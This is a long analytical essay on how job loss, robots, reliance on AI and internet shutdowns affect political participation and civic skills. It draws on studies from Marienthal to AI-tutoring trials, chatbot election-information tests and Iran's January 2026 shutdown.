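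People in Marienthal seem to have kept their political loyalties. The Social Democrats won 80% of the vote in 1929 and 79% in 1932. Turnout stayed above 90%, but voting was compulsory, so this is weak evidence of people's interest. Political activity between elections had weakened. Of the 37 members of the local Young Socialist Workers, only 7 were unemployed, and one officer gave up politics when he lost his job.

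Trust between neighbours may have suffered too. In 1928–29 the authorities received 9 reports, usually anonymous, of villagers working while claiming relief, and 3 of these were false. In 1930–31 they received 28, of which 21 were false. But the researchers also saw neighbours sharing food, and local officials thought people were about as public-spirited as before.

### How much can one village show?

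It is unclear from the membership figures how much of the decline the closure caused. Most of the figures start in 1927, two years before the factory began to close, so some members may have left before the closure for other reasons. Others had moved away, and the glee club lost many members because the factory's office staff left the village. The researchers had no similar village with a working factory to compare with Marienthal. They also could not separate the effects of losing work from those of poverty, which was so severe that some families had begun to eat horse meat or even dogs.

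Jahoda and colleagues exaggerated when they called Marienthal a totally unemployed community. University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* says about half the workers had no job. People in a city, with other employers nearby, might still have reacted differently. In Germany, where unemployment was also very high, politics became more violent in the same years, and both the Communists and the Nazis gained votes. Jahoda and colleagues noticed the contrast with Marienthal and guessed that the reason might be that everyone in Marienthal shared the same fate.

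England's handloom weavers were also desperately poor, but they kept organising for decades. One likely reason is that they still had work, so they had employers to bargain with and prices to defend. The people of Marienthal had no employer to strike against, and by 1932 hardly any of them believed the factory would reopen, so they had little to campaign for locally.

Unemployment can also weaken workers who still have jobs. In February 1934, when Austria's government was crushing the Social Democrats, the party's leaders called a general strike. Most workers did not join it, and railwaymen kept the trains running, which let the government move its troops. Workers had many reasons to hold back, including earlier defeats. With so many people looking for work, they also had good reason to fear that they would not get their jobs back after a strike.

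### Robots and union membership

Factories that bring in robots often stay open but hire fewer people. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) studied how the use of robots affected union membership in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. The share of employees who belonged to a union fell by about 0.38 percentage points a year in that time, or roughly 6 points in all.

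Most of these countries don't publish union membership figures by region, so the researchers estimated them. They used a large European survey to work out how likely each kind of person, such as a female doctor in her thirties in the Paris region, was to belong to a union. They then used census data to find how many people of each kind lived in each region. The results closely matched separate data from Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom.

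The measure of a region's exposure to robots combined the number of robots each industry had recently added across the country with the number of people in the region who had worked in that industry before robots became common. Suppose a country's carmakers add 5 robots for every 1,000 workers, and no other industry adds any. A region where car plants employed a fifth of all workers has an exposure of 1 robot per 1,000 workers, and a region without car plants has an exposure of zero.

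Strong unions might encourage companies to buy robots, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Agnolin and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using only the part of robot adoption they could predict from worldwide advances in computing and how easily robots could do each industry's work.

On this method, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, reduced union membership by 34% of a standard deviation. That is only about 0.18 percentage points, or half of an average year's decline, because membership varied little once the researchers had removed lasting differences between regions and changes that affected a whole country. A simpler estimate, which does not address the problem of cause and effect, is less than half as large.

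The share of workers in unions fell mainly because jobs moved between industries. If a region has 50 factory workers, 60% of them in a union, and 50 warehouse workers, 10% of them in a union, then 35% of its workers are members. If robots lead the factory to cut 10 jobs and warehouses to add 10, the overall figure falls to 30%, even though the share of members within each industry has not changed. Agnolin and colleagues found that robots had spread most in industries with strong unions, and that those industries' share of jobs then shrank. Many of the new jobs were in areas such as logistics, where people often work alone and for subcontractors who are easy to replace.

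The study found no clear sign that union membership fell within the industries that adopted robots. This is weak evidence that membership held up, because the main estimate is so imprecise that it is also compatible with a fall of about one percentage point for a typical increase in exposure to robots, several times the effect found for regions. The simpler estimate points to a slight rise, but that could be because companies with strong unions are keener to automate.

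Unlike the people of Marienthal, the workers who lost out have not withdrawn from politics. Several studies that Agnolin and colleagues cite found that European regions more exposed to robots gave more votes to radical-right parties. Unions had linked many workers to mainstream left parties and encouraged them to see their problems in terms of class. Weaker unions may therefore have changed how people expressed their discontent, although the voting studies do not prove this.

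### Did laws weaken the unions?

Union membership began to fall in many rich countries in the 1980s, but industrial robots spread quickly only from the mid-1990s, so robots cannot have started the decline. Imports from countries with lower wages also eliminated many factory jobs, and welfare states took over some of the insurance that unions had once provided to their members.

Differences between countries suggest that law and policy strongly affect union membership. Unions in Sweden and Finland help to run unemployment insurance, which gives workers an extra reason to join. Membership there is several times higher than in France, though all three countries use modern machinery. Around 1960, roughly 30% of employees in both the United States and Canada belonged to unions. The share is still close to that in Canada but has fallen to about 10% in the United States. The two countries have similar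 technology, but American law makes it easier for employers to resist a union, and about half of US states ban agreements that require all workers to pay union fees.

The European study compares regions within the same country and year, so a national law that affected every region equally could not explain its results. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether such laws contributed to the overall decline, or by how much. Its findings make it plausible that robots contributed, but give no reason to think robots mattered more than policy.

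In research on the United States that Agnolin and colleagues cite, competition from Chinese imports slightly reduced union membership within manufacturing but increased it in other sectors, such as healthcare and education, where unions were stronger. Robots have had little effect on most schools, hospitals and government offices, which in many countries are now among the most unionised workplaces. AI can do some of the work there, especially the paperwork, so it could reduce employment where unions have so far been fairly safe.

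## Do people learn political skills at work?

A job can teach people political skills, as well as giving them a wage and the power to strike. A nurse who chairs ward meetings, for example, gets practice she could also use in a residents' association or a political party. Many political theorists have believed that work trains people for politics in this way. If they are right, losing work could weaken people's political agency even if the government replaced every lost wage.

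### Confidence, skills and being asked

The political theorist Carole Pateman gave the best-known version of this idea in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that people who have a say in decisions at work come to believe they can influence politics too, and so take part in it more. She expected this to help workers in low-status jobs most, because they tend to be the least politically active.

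In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady argued that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked them. Jobs give people money, practice in running meetings and giving presentations, and colleagues who might ask them to sign a petition or come to a rally.

Both theories predict that people with dull, powerless jobs will be politically passive. A rival theory predicts that bad jobs make people more active, because an insecure or badly paid worker has more reason to protest. *The Political Consequences of Work* (Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues, 2025), a review of 87 studies, found some support for both predictions. People were more politically active if they had higher incomes or used more skills at work, but also if their jobs were insecure. Working hours made no clear difference.

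### Do jobs make people active, or do active people get better jobs?

*Learning about Democracy at Work* (Budd, Lamare and Timming, 2018) compared more than 14,000 workers in 27 countries. Those with more control over their own work and more say in workplace decisions were also more politically active outside work. The pattern did not depend on a few unusual countries.

A survey of 1,212 American employees supports the same conclusion. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez conducted it in November 2019 for *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions. Among union members, 58% said colleagues had drawn them into politics at work, for example by reminding them to vote, compared with 36% of other workers. Of the people who could easily find a similar job, 28% discussed politics with colleagues every week, compared with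 16% of those who would find it very difficult.

But these surveys compare different people at one moment, so they may mistake who gets a job for what the job teaches. Suppose a town has 100 outgoing workers and 100 quiet ones. Whatever their jobs, 60% of the outgoing workers and 20% of the quiet ones are politically active. Outgoing people are better at getting jobs that involve meetings and decisions, so the town looks like this:

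| Type of job | Outgoing workers | Quiet workers | Share who are politically active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a say in decisions | 80, of whom 48 are active | 20, of whom 4 are active | 52% |
| Has no say in decisions | 20, of whom 12 are active | 80, of whom 16 are active | 28% |

In this example, a survey would show a gap of 24 percentage points even though the jobs have taught nobody anything. Political activity might also lead to better jobs, for example if someone learns to run meetings in a party and is then promoted at work.

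Selenko and colleagues note that most of the evidence for the training theories has this weakness. They cite a 2003 study by Lisa Schur as an exception. Schur linked political activity to income but not to hours worked, which fits the view that jobs help people take part in politics by giving them resources.

The Swedish political scientist Per Adman tried to solve the problem by questioning the same people twice. In *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?* (2008), he reports that experience at work had no effect on political activity. He used interviews from 1997 and a postal survey from 1999, and 1,054 people took part in both. Adman recorded how often people helped to make decisions in meetings, gave presentations, and planned or chaired meetings at work. In the 1997 answers alone, people who did more of this were more politically active, as other researchers had found.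 But among people who had been equally active in 1997, those with more of this experience were no more active two years later.

Adman's result is strong evidence against a large, quick effect but weaker evidence against a slow one, and he acknowledges that two years may be too short. His method could also miss the effect of skills that people had already learned. If a woman had chaired meetings for twenty years before 1997, any effect on her would already have shown up in how politically active she was that year. He also didn't test the effect of workers helping to run the whole company, which Pateman thought would be the largest.

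An older Swedish study, Robert Karasek's *Job Socialization* (2004), did find an effect. It followed 1,508 working men from 1968 to 1974. Men whose jobs were demanding but let them make many of their own decisions became more active in politics and in their leisure time. The study's longer time span might explain why its result differs from Adman's, but ambitious men might also have been taking on more both at work and outside it. In Germany, *Political Spillovers of Workplace Democracy in Germany* (2022) links works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm, to greater interest in politics. That link remained after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between individuals, but people can be interested in politics without taking part.

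Work probably teaches some people political skills or confidence, but much of the gap in ordinary surveys seems to reflect who gets the better jobs. Adman thinks education influences political activity much more than experience at work does.

### Colleagues who vote

The evidence that colleagues influence each other is better. *Organizational Civic Culture* (Hurst, Kaga and colleagues, 2025) links the job histories and voting records of 28 million Americans and uses job changes to separate a workplace's influence from a worker's own habits. Suppose two people who vote equally often leave the same firm, one for a company where most people vote and the other for a company where few do. If the first then votes more often than the second, their new colleagues may be the reason.

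The researchers concluded that working with people who vote makes a person more likely to vote. The effect was larger in elections with low turnout, among people who had been less politically engaged, and where more colleagues supported the same party. It also spread to other people in the worker's household. Someone who was becoming more interested in politics might have looked for a politically active workplace, which would make the effect look larger than it is. This was probably uncommon, since 59% of the employees in Hertel-Fernandez's survey said their colleagues' political views had not mattered at all when they chose where to work.

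Voting takes little skill, so these workers may have picked up a habit or a sense of what others expected of them. Colleagues can also draw people into more demanding political activity. *Workplace networks and political selection*, which uses data on Sweden's whole population, reports that people who work with a politician are more likely to become candidates, usually on the same side of politics.

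Losing a job can cut people off from this kind of contact. In his 1997 survey, Adman found that unemployed Swedes voted less, contacted officials less and were less likely to do things such as sign petitions, though they were no less active in political parties. These differences remained after he allowed for social and economic background. Lack of motivation explained little of them, although Jahoda and colleagues had thought the unemployed of Marienthal were resigned. Unemployed Swedes had less money, belonged to fewer organisations and knew fewer people who might ask them to take part. Their grievances made them somewhat more active, but not enough to make up for this. This part of Adman's work is open to the same objection he raised against others, because it compares people at one moment.

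It is uncertain who would lose most if workplaces stopped drawing people into politics. *Reinforcing the educational divide at work* (Geurkink, Akkerman and Sluiter, 2025) argues that educated people have better access to political experience at work, which widens their lead over others. Colleagues also influenced voting more among American graduates. Yet Hertel-Fernandez found that opportunities to practise civic skills were more equal at work than in other parts of life. Work may therefore favour educated people while still being the best place for others to gain political experience.

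### Robots and voter turnout

*Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compares two causes of lost factory work in the US between 2000 and 2016, industrial robots and imports from China. It measures an area's exposure to robots by its mix of industries, much as Agnolin and colleagues did when they linked robots to falling union membership in Europe. It also separates cause from effect in a similar way, using only the part of American robot use that can be predicted from robot use in five European countries.

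One extra robot for every 1,000 workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by about 1 percentage point. That is an estimated 13 fewer voters per robot, compared with an earlier estimate of about six jobs lost per robot. The country added roughly 80,000 robots every eight years, which suggests that robots reduced the number of votes by about a million over eight years. This total is rougher than the local estimate because comparing areas measures how far turnout in some fell behind turnout in others, not how much it changed nationwide.

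Imports did not reduce turnout, and may have raised it in elections to the House of Representatives, even though they lowered incomes at least as much as robots did. A typical difference in exposure to robots lowered household income by $571 a year per adult, compared with $762 for imports. Lost income alone therefore cannot explain why people in areas with more robots voted less.

Individual survey answers suggest that it was the people most at risk of automation who stopped voting. Americans whose exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted in the last presidential election. But the researchers estimated each person's exposure partly from their father's occupation and education, which might affect voting in other ways.

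To find out why robots and imports had different effects, Chugunova and colleagues asked 835 Americans to read a news story about factory layoffs. They randomly assigned each person a version in which the cause was new technology, foreign competition or a reorganisation. When the cause was technology, 49.5% said nobody could have prevented the layoffs, compared with 30.3% when it was trade. Only 6% thought the federal government could have prevented them when the cause was technology, compared with 21% for trade. People who think a government can do nothing about their problem have less reason to vote.

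That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the stories made anyone less likely to vote. Readers of all three versions strongly agreed that voting was important, and only 9% of those who read about technology thought the government should do nothing. Politicians may also have contributed to the fall in turnout. Presidential campaigns showed fewer and cheaper television advertisements in areas exposed to robots, and the advertisements there were more likely to link jobs with trade. Turnout still fell when the researchers allowed for campaign spending, so a lack of attention from campaigns cannot fully explain the fall.

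Workers in other rich democracies show a similar pattern. In *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (2024), Valentina Gonzalez-Rostani used surveys from several countries and found that workers more exposed to automation were less likely to vote, protest or feel close to a party. The grievance theory would have predicted more protest. The differences were smaller among wealthier people and where unions were strong. Robots also seem to reduce union membership, so automation may weaken the organisations that help affected workers stay politically active.

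### Does expecting AI to take jobs put people off politics?

People might withdraw from politics before AI takes their jobs. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers allowed for their politics and background.

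The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. People then leaned only slightly towards pessimism, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. Pessimism is still the more common view in a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, which Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*.

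Granulo and co-authors also ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some read about a future in which AI mainly replaced workers, and others about one in which it mainly created jobs. Those who read about AI replacing workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. ScienceBlog reports that the effect was "very large", meaning that the groups' average answers were far apart compared with how much individuals usually differ. But the experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so the hopeful story may have caused some of the gap by raising people's trust.

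People's answers in a survey are also a poor guide to what they will do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy the chance to sign a real online petition about automation and AI. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when they got a link at the end of the survey. An experiment that changes what people say they are willing to do may therefore have a much smaller effect on what they do.

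Battiston and colleagues also had some people read a politician's statement about these technologies first. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points and did not clearly reduce people's willingness to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by about 3 points. These results partly conflict with Granulo and co-authors' finding that gloomy predictions put people off politics. Granulo and co-authors also advise telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's effects on jobs, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. That message might make people feel that their vote matters, but Battiston and colleagues' results suggest that if it mainly reassures them, they may see less need to act.

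About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found that the statements no longer affected which policies they wanted. Experiments like these, in which people read a few paragraphs once, cannot show how people would respond to watching colleagues lose their jobs over several years.

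## Is reliance on AI weakening the skills that self-government needs?

AI could also weaken people's political skills even if they keep their jobs. Someone who asks a chatbot to read the council's budget and draft a letter of complaint gets less practice at both. Most research on how AI use affects skills concerns arithmetic, programming and medicine, not politics. People in these studies often do worse on their own after relying on AI, but some learn more with its help. Much seems to depend on whether they ask for answers or explanations.

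### Losing the AI halfway through

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" produced the right result at once. They then removed the AI without warning, and people did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

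The second experiment repeated the first with a better design. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
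| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

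In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints and 89% for people who ignored the AI. All three groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have preferred hints.

Each session lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would fade within an hour or build up over years of daily use. The control group had also just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, so some of the gap may come from that extra practice rather than from any loss of ability in the AI group. People who skip a fraction problem because it earns them nothing might still persist for months with a campaign against a rent rise.

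### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to write a program with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole program. That group finished the program about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check code written by AI.

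Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, describes six ways in which the developers used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 39% |
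| Began with a question or two, but eventually had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

Developers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI. With groups this small, one strong programmer could change an average a lot, and better programmers may ask better questions. Still, the pattern matches the one for fractions. The developers without AI also made more mistakes, and Anthropic suspects that fixing them made the developers better at finding errors.

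Other students have learned more with AI than without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They chose at random who could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, whose average was 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. The benefit faded for the 9% who had it write the essay.

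AI designed for teaching may do better still. In a trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils tutored by LearnLM, a Google model for education, corrected their mistakes as well as pupils with human tutors did, and they did better on the topics that followed.

Contractor and Reyes's students spent the same time studying with AI as without it. At home, a student can stop as soon as the chatbot has answered the question. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which were much harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, time spent on word problems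 fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not measurably change in Grade 5, where children are about ten.

The researchers also looked at college placement tests. On supervised tests, students' odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A class that would once have got 60% of the word problems right would now get about 53%. On unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%, presumably because many students were asking a chatbot.

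Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, and the study times came from different students than the test results. The 25% figure is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with a fall of 2% to 44%. But a change in teaching or in the quality of students would be unlikely to lower supervised scores while raising unsupervised ones. AI is therefore the most likely explanation, and it seems to have led many students to study and learn less.

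### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

These students and developers risk never-skilling, because they use AI before they have learned to do the work. There is less evidence that AI deskills experts. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill by using AI.

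In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They counted only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

If the doctors had become less observant, about six more patients in every hundred went home with an unnoticed growth. But the later patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed at the centres in those months. The study cannot rule out either explanation because it had no group of doctors who never used AI.

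A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after they stopped.

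The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Most of the doctors did only about 100 examinations with AI, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish doctors may have behaved differently because they still had AI for other patients and had got used to its help.

Experience may help people learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later, unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If this holds more widely, the main danger is to the next generation of experts, and a profession could look competent for years until the people who trained without AI retire.

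### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can weaken operators' skills in chemical plants and aircraft, where computers did the routine work and a person had to take over when something went wrong. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand get worse at it, yet an emergency demands more skill than normal operation. A more reliable machine fails less often, so its operator gets less practice at taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

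Watching a machine is a poor substitute for running it. Even highly motivated people can't closely watch a screen for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Companies also install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, then ask those operators to judge whether it is right. Bainbridge thought they couldn't do this. She noted a concern that the plants of her day were running safely on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

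Government officials could also lose skills by relying on AI. Suppose AI drafts every decision in a benefits office and officials approve the drafts. The first officials have decided thousands of cases themselves, so they notice when a draft ignores a claimant's disability. Their successors have only ever approved drafts. If a minister has the system changed so that it wrongly rejects more people, these successors may not notice. Even if they do, they cannot threaten to go back to deciding cases by hand, because they do not know how. This leaves them with less leverage, since they are less able to refuse an order.

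*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Supervisors must approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and long use of AI also weakens the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The paper reviews earlier research and does not test the idea with a new experiment. But if it is right, laws that require a human to supervise AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, may protect people less each year unless the supervisors keep practising their skills.

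An AI summary doesn't show journalists what it leaves out. A reporter who has read twenty council budgets knows what a normal one looks like and may wonder why this year's has no line for road repairs, but a reporter who has read only AI summaries has no full budgets to compare them with. But AI also lets a local paper with two reporters search thousands of pages they wouldn't otherwise have opened. The paper might well catch more wrongdoing overall while missing the kinds that the AI misses.

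Most citizens have never read a council budget, so they have less of this skill to lose by relying on AI and may well gain more than they lose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and persuasion, prepared for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked AI which candidates best matched his views. Without this kind of help, many voters would have known nothing about the candidates.

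Citizens also have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators, because they can compare one company's AI with another's, or with a newspaper. But a government might adjust an official chatbot to play down government failures, whereas nobody designs a chemical plant's controls to hide leaks from the people running it. People who could no longer judge the chatbot's answers for themselves would then depend on the government they were trying to check.

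### Tests of political skills

Few studies have directly tested political skills, but people already use AI for some of the tasks that exercise them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations with chatbots involved looking for information, writing or dealing with documents. A tenant who has AI write to the housing department may get a better letter, but she gets less practice at arguing her case.

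*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a civic skill. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, and discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. When they then judged new items alone, they were 15.3% less accurate in the fourth week than at the start.

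That result is weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill. The decline appeared only in the judgements people made just after talking to the chatbot. Their unaided judgements at the start of each session, before they talked to it, did not change significantly. By the end of a session, they may have been tired, bored or briefly out of the habit of thinking for themselves. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have got worse anyway. The study does show fairly well that a month of being corrected by AI did not make people better at spotting fakes.

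Other studies are more encouraging, although they measure knowledge or opinions more than skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had 2,858 people research political issues, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, both groups' knowledge increased by almost exactly the same amount. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), the paper on these trials, found the same result across different issues, AI models and ways of instructing them. The trials did not test whether chatbot users could still research an issue without one.

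People who rely on AI for information do not seem easy to manipulate either, at least over a couple of months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It hardly changed their minds, probably in part because few people talk to chatbots about any particular policy. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people who use AI for most of their political reading.

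AI may be able to teach civic skills such as finding a compromise between people with different opinions. *Agora* (2026) tested a tool that lets students practise this. In a randomised experiment with 44 students, those who used the full version wrote statements that took better account of other people's views, and said they had become better at seeing them. The experiment did not test whether the students could find a compromise in a real dispute, where the other side can refuse to continue.

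None of these studies tested whether people who rely on AI become worse at chairing a meeting, settling a quarrel between members or persuading a neighbour to come to a rally. Organising depends heavily on these skills, which people practise mostly with one another. A chatbot that writes the leaflets might therefore do these skills little harm, but it could do more if members stopped meeting to write the leaflets together. Nobody yet knows how large either effect is, and the results for fractions and code do not settle the question.

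### Wrong answers about voting

Relying on AI also does more immediate harm when its answers are wrong. In a survey before the American midterm elections of November 2026, two in five people said they had used AI to look up election information. That autumn a nonprofit organisation tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search results, with questions that voters often type into Google. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers on how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

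Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website.

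A Washington Post test also found frequent mistakes. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. One guide included a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. The mistakes often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

These results are compatible with the British trials, in which chatbots left people better informed. Thousands of reliable pages discuss climate change, but few give this year's registration deadline for a particular state, and older pages with last year's date are still online. Ordinary search engines also return those outdated pages, and neither American test measured how often voters would have made mistakes without AI. The tests also didn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

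Voters still need to be able to check a chatbot's answer. Someone who knows that the state election office publishes election deadlines can confirm one in a minute. People who don't know this have a harder time, especially if they ask in Spanish. The chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When they answered in Spanish and cited an official source, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish.

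## What happens when a government cuts people off from communication and schooling?

People can keep their political skills and still be unable to use them, because someone else controls the network they use to reach one another. Governments now cut off internet access hundreds of times a year, often during protests. Afghanistan's rulers have also banned girls from secondary school, so many girls will never learn some of those skills.

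### Counting shutdowns

The digital rights organisation Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (Rosson and Anthonio, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for about half of them. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests or political instability with 64, elections with 12 and school exams with 11. Some shutdowns had more than one trigger. Governments said the exam shutdowns were meant to prevent cheating.

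These shutdowns vary widely in size. Access Now counts any deliberate disruption that makes the internet or another electronic service unusable for a particular group or place, from Kenya's blocking of the messaging app Telegram during exams to a blackout of a whole country. It counts each exam period once, however often the connection is cut. Iraq's six exam shutdowns consisted of 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. The Russian government may have imposed hundreds or thousands of cuts in 2025, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* lists only 20 by Russian authorities, because the organisation is still checking the rest.

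Outsiders often struggle to tell a deliberate shutdown from a broken cable or a power failure, and the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports that this problem is growing. Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns they imposed during protests in 2025. This lack of acknowledgement makes shutdowns harder to challenge in court, although a West African court ruled against Senegal that year. Yearly totals therefore show only roughly how often governments impose shutdowns, and they are even less reliable for estimating how many people are affected.

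### Iran in January 2026

On 28 December 2025, shopkeepers and merchants in Tehran's Grand Bazaar began protesting against rising prices and the collapse of Iran's currency. The protests soon spread across the country, and many people called for the end of the Islamic Republic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how, from 29 December, the authorities slowed or cut the internet in particular commercial districts and protest areas while places nearby stayed partly connected. Phones often showed a connection, but apps would not load. The protests kept growing despite these restrictions.

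At 8 p.m. on 8 January, Iran's government began to cut the whole country off from the global internet, and within about two and a half hours almost no traffic was crossing the border. It could do this quickly because nearly all of Iran's internet providers reach the outside world through a gateway run by one state company. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, counted the devices in Iran that were visible from abroad and found that their number fell by 94% to 99% on state, commercial and mobile networks. Iranians could choose between several providers, but this did not protect them from a cut at the shared gateway.

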